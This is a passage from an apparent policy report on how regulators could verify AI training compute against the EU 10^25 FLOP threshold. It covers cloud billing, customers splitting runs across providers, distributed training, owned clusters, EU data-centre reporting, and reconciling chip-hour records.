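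The training data is even harder to identify. A language model receives text as a series of numbers, and a model of biological sequences can process its data in the same way. The calculations could be identical, so a regulator could not use power or network readings to tell the two apart.

Telemetry also shows the stage of development only roughly. The table compares what a classifier would probably find with how the Commission treats the same work under the 10^25 threshold.

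| Work | What the chips do | Likely label | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Update the model repeatedly on a large body of data | Training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The same, usually with less data | Training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Generate answers, score them and update the model | A mixture | Yes, though training a separate scoring model need not count |
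| Generating private synthetic data | Run a finished model | Inference | Yes |
| Testing the model | Run the model | Inference | Need not count |
| Serving users | Run the model | Inference | No |

A classifier could label the last three rows correctly without showing which of them to count. It would correctly label the invented developer's synthetic-data work in May as inference, so a regulator who counted only training would miss about a quarter of the model's total. Counting all inference would include that work, but it would also include the developer's ordinary service to users.

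Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify, because some chips may only generate answers while others update the model. A classifier that judged each chip separately might label most of the job as inference. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs includes no reinforcement learning, so their 98.2% result does not show whether a classifier can identify it.

To settle these questions, a regulator would need the customer's code or training logs, or a statement it had reason to trust. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers do not look at customers' code or data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the cluster running. They suggest that protected areas inside newer chips, including the H100, might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had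 fully validated these methods in commercial use.

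## What is missed when work is spread across accounts and providers?

A cloud provider's meters and telemetry cover only its own hardware. Even if it labeled every job on its machines correctly, it would know nothing about the rest of a run that continued elsewhere. Competing providers have no routine reason to compare customer records, and only the developer holds records of the whole run.

### One run at three providers

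Suppose the invented developer trains a much larger model on H100s, starting at one provider, moving a checkpoint to another and finishing at a third.

| Provider | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | FLOP at 50% utilization | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 20 | 2.40 million | 4.3 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| B | 4,000 | 22 | 2.11 million | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| C | 6,000 | 18 | 2.59 million | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
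| Whole run | | 60 | 7.10 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

At 50% utilization, the whole run exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No provider's share reaches it even at peak speed, so all three could truthfully report that no customer had crossed the threshold.

Using several accounts at one provider can create the same gap, but it is easier to close because the provider already has all the records and only has to find out that the accounts belong to one customer. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a run spread over one provider's data centers, and much harder to detect one spread over several providers.

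They also think a threshold set slightly above the compute of the largest existing models would discourage splitting. If the next generation needs about ten times more compute, a developer would have to find more than ten capable providers to keep every part below the threshold. The argument works well for runs far over the threshold, but the run in the table is only about a quarter over, so two providers would be enough. The EU threshold no longer sits above the largest models, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have needed four.

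### Adding up chip-hours by customer

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require something similar of cloud providers. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and converts it to FLOP.
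2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a compute threshold.
3. As a customer approaches the threshold, the provider checks the company's registration, its directors, the people who ultimately own or control it, and what it wants the chips for.
4. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider cuts off access.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, so few would trigger a warning by accident. They also point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider early notice.

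In the three-provider run, the warnings depend on how usage is converted to FLOP. At an assumed 50% utilization, the customer reaches 38% to 46% of the threshold at each provider, and nobody gets a warning. At peak speed, the customer passes the 80% warning level at Providers A and C and the 50% level at Provider B. All three providers would then have made checks, without knowing that the others were doing the same.

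A running total can overstate the compute used to train a model because it includes everything the customer did. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training itself. The total also keeps growing, so a customer with 100 H100s at 50% utilization would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six years without training anything large. The provider would need to count over a fixed period long enough to capture a slow run.

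Egan and Heim expected customers to split their compute work to avoid being reported, as some bank customers had done with cash deposits. US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but for years regulators did not enforce the rule. After they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks filed many more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid them. If compute reporting follows the same course, a lack of splitting in the early years would be weak evidence of what customers will do once penalties begin.

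### Watching the rate as well as the total

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how fast a customer is computing, in operations per second, because they can spot a large run from its rate sooner than from its total. At 50% utilization, Provider A's 5,000 chips perform about 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second, a pace that would reach 10^25 FLOP in 47 days. The provider would therefore have grounds to ask questions even though the customer left after 20 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 59 days at Provider B and 39 at Provider C.

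Each provider could make this calculation from its own billing data. It is less useful when the developer uses several providers at once, because each sees only part of the total computing speed. It is also less useful when the developer is willing to train slowly.

### How a split run might be detected

The most detailed proposal for finding split runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Their method rests on five assumptions:

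- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
- Providers can record the hardware, duration, energy use and network traffic of each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator, possibly using codes instead of names.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

With the last assumption, Seferis and Fist set a realistic goal of stretching hidden training to three years or more, rather than making it impossible. By then the model would be out of date. Their assumptions about data come largely from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote, and they acknowledge that record sharing is only partly in place.

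Their software first compares each job's total compute, its rate of compute and the speed of the network between its machines with three limits. A job over all three counts as training, a job over one or two as potentially training, and a job under all three as something else. The limit on total compute is deliberately low so that this step doesn't exclude the parts of a divided run. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

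The software then combines the jobs it has kept for each customer. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold or the limit on the rate, an official inspects the customer. With pooled records, the software would catch the three-provider run from its total compute.

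Rahman and Tajdari object that this defense fails if a tenant can disguise training as other work. They are only partly right. Seferis and Fist sort jobs by size, and they argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation it needs, so a disguised large job is still large. But a large service answering users' questions would be flagged too, and a disguise could work when the inspector tries to tell the two apart.

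The rate limit could also lead to many inspections. To stop anyone from reaching 10^25 FLOP in under three years, it would have to be about 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 210 H100s at 50% utilization. The 800-chip Japanese cluster would exceed it several times over. A 10^26 threshold would raise the limit to about 2,100 chips and affect far fewer customers. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because few companies can afford to train leading models, though many more can afford 210 chips.

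The assumption of fewer than ten providers is also weaker than it looks, because it includes only companies that could host a whole frontier run. Part of a run would fit on a smaller provider's cluster, and a pool limited to the largest providers would miss that part.

Identifying customers is probably the weakest point. The software searches for combinations within one customer's jobs, so if the developer had rented from Providers A, B and C through three companies with no visible common owner, it would treat them as three unrelated customers. Only the limit on the rate would still apply. Egan and Heim suggest government spot checks and rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners, but expect some customers to hide their identity anyway.

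### Does the method survive distributed training?

Until recently, training one model at several distant sites at once was impractical because it required very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how that is changing. It defines distributed training as using several distant sites under one coordinator, and decentralized training as using chips contributed by a community with nobody in charge. A decentralized run might have no single customer whose chip-hours a regulator could add up.

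Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results with the other sites, rather than combining them after every step. This often cuts traffic between sites, by a factor of up to 500. When INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained, the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues conclude that splitting a run between providers in parallel has become much more feasible, and that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. They think compute remains relevant. The methods reduce communication, not calculation, so the chip-hours still appear in somebody's records.

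Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold cut in data exchange would leave a large, regular flow, and that a training run shouldn't normally exchange data with the outside world at all. The second claim is already out of date for the biggest developers, since Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centers. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would miss a training run whose parts exchange almost nothing until the end. For example, a developer might train the components of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them afterwards, though nobody had shown that this works at the scale of leading models.

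Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how much a developer would lose by splitting a training run across many small sites. In the simulation, the developer owns all the sites, and each has at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, a registration limit proposed for an international agreement. Ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second link the sites, and training can last about two years.

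The loss appears as an efficiency factor:

equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency

Equivalent compute is the amount a single cluster would have needed for the same training. Efficiency falls mainly because averaging many separately trained copies of the model wastes some of their work. It also falls because the copies diverge between synchronizations and because the sites compress the updates they send. The table gives Rahman's estimates, with the operations calculated from the formula.

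| Equivalent compute | Sites | Efficiency | Operations performed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 2.7 × 10^25 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 15% | 2.5 × 10^26 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.5 × 10^26 | $3.8 billion |

Efficiency is higher in the last row, where the simulation has two sites share each copy of the model and synchronizes the copies every three steps instead of every 18 or 19. The models would also be worse than the first column suggests, because small sites cannot hold a very large model and the developer ends up training a smaller one for too long. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would only match a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25.

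These losses partly help a regulator, because a developer that wanted the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP would perform 2.7 times as many operations. The records would include the extra chip time, but the regulator would have to find all of them to count it in full.

A cloud tenant could rent a few large clusters with fast connections, so it would lose much less efficiency than Rahman's developer, who owns small hidden sites. At 1 gigabit per second, Rahman's efficiency estimate for 10^25 rises from 37% to 82%. But unlike that developer, the tenant would leave billing records with outside companies.

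The simulation poses a bigger problem for the plan to link jobs by the data they exchange. Rahman's 34 sites compress their updates 150-fold and synchronize every 19 steps, which together cut traffic by a factor of about 2,850. A limit set a thousand times below conventional traffic would miss them, and one low enough to catch them would also pick up more ordinary business traffic, because each site sends and receives less than 40 megabits per second.

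The estimates are more reliable for some rows than others. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, but the 10^25 case involves 160 billion parameters and 34 copies, and the 10^26 case more than 2,000 copies. The largest real decentralized run he cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, a review by the AI research organization Epoch AI, such training is growing about 20-fold a year, but its developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. Ansari warns that if the trend continues, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

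Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as nearly useless, since operators can encrypt it and vary its pattern. He prefers a registry of chip locations, short-notice inspections, audits of spending and rewards for whistleblowers. A registry would do little about split rentals, because the chips would be where the cloud provider said they were. Whistleblowers and audits would help more. If a developer rents from three providers, its own accounts may be the only place where all the payments appear together.

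### What it costs to pool records

**Commercial secrecy.** A record of a customer's chip-hours can reveal that the customer is training a new model and roughly how large it will be. Some cloud providers build competing models, so customers would object to those providers seeing such records. Providers could instead report to a regulator under coded identifiers. Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest to each other. Providers A and B could use it to learn that they share a customer, but they would still need another way to add up the chip-hours. The method would also fail if the customer had used different names.

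Heim and colleagues propose that providers could protect privacy by reporting only customers they have reasonable grounds to suspect. That would work poorly when a run is split across providers, because a provider that sees one unremarkable part may have no grounds for suspicion.

US antitrust law may limit the customer information that competitors can exchange. Egan and Heim take some encouragement from cybersecurity, where the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend official guidance for compute records, and possibly legislation. Privacy law may also apply when records cross borders. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a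 provider could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would pass some information on. A run split between countries would be visible only if those governments cooperated.

Providers would have to agree on what to count before anyone could add up their figures. Chip-hours on different chips are not equivalent, since an A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. One provider might report hours reserved and another only hours in use. If a provider and its reseller both reported the same rental, the total would count it twice. The FOCUS billing standard would remove some of these differences, but combining the records would also require each customer to have the same identifier at every provider, and billing account numbers differ between providers.

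## What records exist for clusters that developers own?

The methods for adding up a split run work only if someone other than the developer holds some of the records. When a developer trains on its own cluster, it has all the records, and often no one else has any. About half of the computing power available to the five best-equipped American developers is in clusters they own.

### What disappears with the bill

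Suppose the invented developer buys its 1,000 chips instead of renting them. The June run takes just as long, and the scheduler can write the same job records. But no company meters the chips to charge for them, so there is no invoice or underlying usage file.

A developer that owns its cluster also has no trading partner with an interest in accurate usage figures. A cloud provider loses money if it bills too few hours, and its tenant may complain if it bills too many. An official who doubts a tenant's account of its compute can ask the provider about the same month, but one who doubts an owner's account can only ask the owner again.

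Some companies bill their own departments for shared machines, but both copies of the bill then sit inside the same company.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All of them except Meta rent chips to other companies, so these figures don't show who used the hardware.

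Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and serving users. It measures this in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed compared with an H100. The figures cover the chips available to each developer, including idle ones.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
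|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and they account for 48% of the total. Meta and SpaceXAI also rent a little, which brings the rented share to about half. The split is uncertain mainly because of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic's share would be 38% if Google and Meta were both at the top of their ranges and 57% if both were at the bottom.

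Published figures support only a rough minimum for the share of the world's AI compute that owners use themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google has about a quarter of all AI compute and Meta about a tenth. Google says that around half of its AI computing goes to its cloud division, and Epoch AI guesses that about a third of that half runs Google's own models for business customers. That would mean Google uses about two thirds of its chips itself. With Meta and SpaceXAI included, owners used at least 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented another 15% to 20%. The remaining half includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work as well as smaller cloud customers, and nobody has published a reliable split.

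A cluster can also move from one group to the other. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that xAI had the Colossus sites near Memphis to itself until May 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. A regulator looking for an outside customer's bill for Colossus 1 would have found none in April and a very large one a few months later. Anthropic, meanwhile, was planning to buy many TPUs of its own.

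The ranges in the table suggest that ownership is not the main obstacle to an outside estimate. SpaceXAI used mostly its own group's chips but has the narrowest range, because the company had published chip counts and the sites had one main user. Google and Meta have the widest ranges because their AI labs share hardware with advertising, search and, at Google, cloud customers.

### What an owner's records show

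An owner still leaves a paper trail, most of it about capacity.

| Record | What it shows | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase invoices | Capacity bought | The seller, which may be a server maker |
| Asset register and depreciation | Capacity owned | Auditors, and lenders if the chips secure a loan |
| Internal cost allocation | Use by department, if the company measures it | Usually nobody |
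| Job records | Use by each job, in chip-hours | Usually nobody |
| Electricity bills | Use by the whole site, in kilowatt-hours | The electricity supplier |
| Grid-connection agreements | The most power the site can draw | The network operator |
| Building permits | The size of the planned building | The local authority |

A purchase invoice gives the type and number of chips, much as a cloud contract would. The chip designer's copy may not name the final owner, though. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so an official might have to follow the chips through two or three companies. A company that designs its own chips can still leave purchase records. Google, for example, buys its TPUs through Broadcom.

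Smuggling leaves gaps in chip ownership records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled chips from its totals and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024.

Developers also buy chips well before they use them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 but had only about 3.4 million running, because servers take weeks or months to assemble and install. Counting purchases would have overstated Google's working capacity by almost half.

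**Company accounts.** An asset register lists what a company owns, when it bought each item and what it paid. Depreciation spreads that cost over the years the company expects to use the equipment. If the invented developer paid $36 million for its machines and spread the cost evenly over six years, it would record $500,000 in depreciation every month, whether the chips trained a model or sat idle.

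Published accounts are even less detailed. SpaceX's filing for its share listing shows that depreciation on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, but it combines cloud rental with other infrastructure costs. Epoch AI could therefore only estimate SpaceXAI's cloud spending at between $1 billion and $2 billion a year.

Several parties may have a stake in one cluster. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers through joint ventures or companies set up for the purpose, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar structure. Shared ownership makes the owner harder to identify, but investors and lenders have their own reasons to check that the chips exist.

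**Internal cost allocation.** A company that divides its computing costs among departments could show a regulator how much went to its AI lab. Companies' public statements about this are too vague to help. Google has said that half its AI computing goes to its cloud division, but not whether it measured that in power, money or computing speed.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI points out that if 70% of the spending was on AI, the core business could still have taken as little as 30% of the AI portion, because all non-AI spending also counts as core business.

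Meta's internal ledger presumably has better numbers, but its categories may not match the legal ones. The company trains its recommendation systems on thousands of GPUs, and some of these systems use the same general architecture as language models. An official would need to know which models each department's total includes.

**Job records.** Of the records in the table, only job records can tie chip-hours to a particular run. In late 2024, for example, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use it to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. Purchase invoices for the cluster would have shown about three times as many chips as that run used.

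The electricity bill is the main record of a cluster's use that an outside company routinely produces. An H100 and its share of the server and other computing equipment need about 1.45 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI, so the electricity used can be roughly converted into chip-hours.

The lease invoice for the invented developer's June run included 720,000 kilowatt-hours. If computing equipment had used all of it at that rate, the chips would have run for about 496,000 hours. If cooling and other building systems had added 30% to the computing load, the figure would be about 381,000 hours. The scheduler recorded 437,440 hours, so the bill gives the right order of magnitude but would not settle a close case. The bill also includes power drawn by idle servers and leaves out any power the site generated itself.

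Power figures for a whole company are more useful when they can be compared with another estimate. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and estimated 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024 the two methods were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill for them, so the second method is unavailable.

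Permits and grid-connection records can exist before the first chip arrives, and they indicate an upper limit on how many chips the site can run. A 100-megawatt connection could run at most about 69,000 H100s at full power, and fewer after accounting for cooling. The size of the connection would not show how much of the building the owner filled, or whether the machines inside used AI chips.

### When the building belongs to someone else

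In colocation, a company installs its own servers in somebody else's building, as in the hypothetical building lease. That lease covered a whole site, but many colocation buildings house several clients' equipment.

When a developer houses its own chips in a colocation facility, the landlord has a commercial reason to track power use and keeps records that the developer does not control. This outside record would not exist if the developer also owned the building. But the landlord may not know which chips are drawing the power, and a reading for a shared building combines all its clients' use. The developer has the purchase invoices and job records, so a regulator would need both companies' records to compare electricity use with the number of chips installed.

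A third company may sit between the landlord and the AI developer. Oracle leases its data centers, spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment, and rents chips to OpenAI. The landlord knows how much power the building uses, Oracle knows the chip-hours, and OpenAI knows the jobs. An official who asked the landlord about OpenAI might learn only that Oracle was the tenant. When a developer puts its own chips in a landlord's building, however, there is no company in between, so no outside company has a record of chip-hours.

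### Europe's test of reporting by operators

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU already requires operators of data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report to a European database every year. The reports include the owner and operator, the location, the installed power, and the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment. They also include an indicator for server capacity, but nothing on AI chips, customers or what the computing is used for.

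The 500-kilowatt size limit is low enough to cover the clusters that matter for AI rules. That much power would run about 340 H100s at 1.45 kilowatts each, and at 50% utilization they would need almost two years to perform 10^25 operations. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would need a little over one year with the same power.

Operators had until September 2024 to submit their first reports, which covered 2023. The consultancy EY and two research institutes examined the results for the European Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which does not represent the Commission's official position. They counted reports from 770 data centers, 35% of the 2,199 they estimated to exist.

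| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The analysts had no usable data from six countries, including Czechia and Romania. Estonia did send something, but as ranges instead of exact figures.

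The true compliance rate could be well above or below 35%, because nobody had a full list of Europe's data centers. No national government could supply the total for its own territory. The analysts relied partly on a directory of entries that companies submit voluntarily, and they could not tell how many of the 2,199 data centers were large enough to have to report. Of the 770 that did report, only 608 were known to exceed 500 kilowatts.

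Some of the gaps arose because authorities in Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Operators also had technical trouble, especially when uploading many entries at once. The Green Web Foundation wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report.

Colocation was another cause. Colocation data centers made up 54% of the buildings that reported, and their operators often could not see how clients' servers were performing or had contracts that kept the information confidential. A compute-reporting rule for building operators would face the same problem more severely, because operators can see less of their clients' chip-hours than of their electricity use.

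Most of the submitted forms were nearly complete. About 97% had a valid entry for total energy use, but any entry counted as valid unless it was blank or was zero where zero made no sense. The analysts warned that outliers or confused units had probably distorted some averages. People they interviewed thought the average for back-up generators was far from reality.

The installed power figures appear to have a similar problem. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing power and 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of computing use in the year, so it would have run at about 10% of capacity. The medians, which a few extreme entries barely affect, imply about 48%. A likely explanation is that some operators entered watts instead of kilowatts, which would make a small site look like a giant AI cluster.

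The analysts still considered a sample of roughly one in three useful for finding trends, and the Commission has continued with its plans. It published a revised draft of an energy rating scheme on 2 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, argued in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2025) that the EU did not yet have reliable enough baseline data to set minimum performance standards. Its members would have to meet those standards, so it had an interest in delay, but the weaknesses in the data were real.

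Compute rules would need better coverage than energy statistics do. An average can still be accurate when many sites are missing, but one unreported cluster could have trained the model that a regulator was looking for.

The search would at least be shorter, because only 272 of the sites that reported a size were above 2 megawatts. That is enough power for about 1,400 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in about 170 days at 50% utilization. If large sites were as likely to report as small ones, the complete list for the EU might have about 800 entries. Officials could compare a list of that length with the customer records of electricity suppliers and network operators, and write to any owners missing from the list.

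## Could an operator falsify the records?

Even with a complete list of clusters, officials would be asking each operator for records that it wrote itself. An operator can alter almost anything on its own systems, from job records to chip readings, without breaking into anything, whereas a tenant can do little to alter its cloud provider's records. But other companies hold records of some of the same activity, and an operator's false entry may not match theirs.

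### What a tenant and an operator can reach

A tenant controls the programs on the machines it rents. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a tenant does not control the provider's underlying operating system, the software that divides the machines among customers, or the hardware. A tenant can therefore disguise its work but cannot access the provider's meters.

Tenants who run their own Slurm scheduler on rented machines can alter its job records, but doing so would be risky while the provider still had its own figures. If the invented developer had deleted half of its June job records, the on-demand bill would still have shown 480,000 chip-hours, and an official could have asked what the chips were doing during the hours missing from the records.

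A company that operates its own cluster controls both sides of that comparison. Its own staff hold the two senior roles in Slurm's accounting database. According to SchedMD's *User Permissions*, people in either role can add, change or remove any object in the database, such as a user or an account. Those in the higher role can also change anything on the running scheduler. Coordinators, usually the managers of a team's account, can move jobs from one account to another.

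These powers have ordinary uses, since people leave and researchers charge jobs to the wrong budget. But an official who used account names to separate pre-training from other work would be relying on labels that a team's manager could change. The database also runs on the site's own server, so the person who administers that server may be able to change records without having a role in Slurm.

The default settings of Slurm and Prometheus can leave an operator with no records of an old run, so it may not have to alter anything to conceal one. An official who found no records for a particular month would have trouble proving that anyone had hidden them.

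### Who controls each record

| Record | Who can change it | Who outside the company may hold a copy | What a false entry would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's usage file | The provider | The tenant, if it exported the file | The tenant's payments and job records |
| Job records | The operator's Slurm and database administrators | Usually nobody | Chip readings and the training program's own logs |
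| Chip readings | The operator's monitoring staff | Usually nobody | The electricity meter |
| Traffic counters on switches | The operator's network staff | A telecoms company, for traffic that leaves the site | The list of machines in each job |
| Electricity bill | The supplier | The supplier | Chip readings and cooling logs |
| Chip purchase invoices | Seller and buyer, each for its own copy | The seller, and sometimes a lender | A count of the machines |
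| Payments | The bank | The bank and the other party | Invoices and contracts |

Job records contain the most information about a run, but they are among the easiest records for the operator to change. The supplier's electricity bill is much harder to falsify, but it covers the whole site, not individual runs.

How easily an official can detect a false record also depends on what the operator changes. If the operator leaves out a job, the records won't account for all the time the company's chips were available. If it records a training job as a service for users, the total stays the same, so an official who only added up the hours would not notice.

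Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based compute estimates with a regulator's estimate based on the energy used in training. Each extra method makes under-reporting harder, because the false figures have to agree with one another. They concede that the comparison cannot detect fraud, since all the inputs come from the developer. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

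### Why chip readings need protection from the operator

When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work, the classifier still had accurate readings from the chips to analyze.

An operator could falsify the readings without disguising its workload, because it controls all the software between the chip and the official. It could replace the readings after the chip produced them, or submit genuine readings from a different day. Even an accurate classifier can only classify the readings it receives. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that, when the adversary is the operator, something in the hardware prevents it from switching off the readings, changing them or feeding invented ones to the monitor. The monitoring program would also need protection, because an operator could otherwise swap it for one that labels everything as inference. Ansari notes that chipmakers designed today's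 counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

A measurement from outside the machine avoids part of this problem. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 programs on a desktop computer and compared the chip's reported power with readings from a plug-in electricity meter, aligned to within half a second. Altering the computer's software cannot change what such a meter records. At a data center, the nearest equivalent is the electricity supplier's meter, which measures hundreds or thousands of machines together.

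Another argument is that an evader would have to defeat monitoring at the chip, the cluster and the building all at once, so each layer makes evasion harder. This is true of a tenant, but an operator that runs all three monitoring systems can alter all three. For an operator, the argument depends on how many of the measurements someone else controls.

### What auditors already certify

Companies already pay outsiders to check some of their records, and a regulator might hope to rely on that work.

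A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, without misstatements large enough to influence people who rely on them. Auditors often start by setting that threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $50 million for a company with a profit of $1 billion. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 8 million chip-hours are worth $20 million, so an auditor could miss them and still have done the job properly.

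When a company owns its chips, a financial audit may not catch a false job record, because the record doesn't change any total in the accounts. An audit is better evidence of the company's computing capacity than of how that capacity was used, because auditors check that expensive equipment exists, sometimes by counting it.

Cloud providers commission service-organization control (SOC) reports to reassure their customers. The reports follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, which can include the system that calculates their bills. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, other subjects such as availability and the accuracy of processing. In a Type 2 report, the more thorough version of either, the auditor tests samples over several months to see whether the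 controls worked.

A SOC 1 report on billing is probably the closest existing thing to a certificate of chip-hours. It would give a regulator some assurance that an employee could not secretly change a customer's recorded usage, but less assurance that senior managers could not, since they are well placed to override the controls. A developer that uses its whole cluster itself has little reason to commission a report, because it has no customers to reassure.

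Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. US securities rules have long accepted this method for brokers' records, and Amazon's cloud offers a mode in which even the account's most privileged user cannot delete a protected file early. An operator that sent each job record to such a system when the job ended could not change the record before that date.

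Write-once storage mainly helps show when a record was made, since an operator can still enter false data or leave jobs out. A record that the operator locked in June, before anyone asked about the run, is more convincing than one it exported in October. A regulator could get much the same benefit by collecting a daily cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the record file. If anyone changed the file afterwards, the code would no longer match. The operator would have to hand over the contents only if a question arose.

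None of these safeguards covers FLOP because investors wanted reliable profit figures, cloud customers wanted security and correct bills, and securities regulators wanted records to be preserved. To certify training compute, an auditor would need a rule about which jobs count, an accepted way to measure utilization and a margin of error. The European Commission has supplied versions of the rule and the margin of error, but the auditor would still have to take utilization from the operator's own readings. Auditors already check some non-financial figures, such as greenhouse gas emissions, so certifying chip-hours looks achievable, though certifying FLOP would be much harder.

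### Accounting for every chip-hour

Accountants look for missing money by reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining any difference. An official could do the same with chip-hours. The figures below are invented.

Suppose an operator with 16,384 H100s declares that it trained one model on them over 90 days, using 6 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. That comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. An official checking the declaration would start by calculating the most computation the chips could have done in those 90 days.

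1. Multiplying 16,384 chips by 90 days and 24 hours gives 35.4 million chip-hours.
2. The job records explain 24 million: the 6 million for the declared model and 18 million for serving users and other work.
3. Repair records explain another 3 million, when machines were switched off.
4. That leaves 8.4 million chip-hours with no explanation.

At 40% utilization, the missing hours could account for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (8.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4), enough to train an undeclared model above the threshold.

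The gap may also have an innocent explanation. In the June run, about 9% of the billed chip-hours were missing from the job records because of spare chips and waiting time. Here the gap is 24%, equivalent to about 3,900 chips sitting unused all quarter, so the official has good reason to ask about it.

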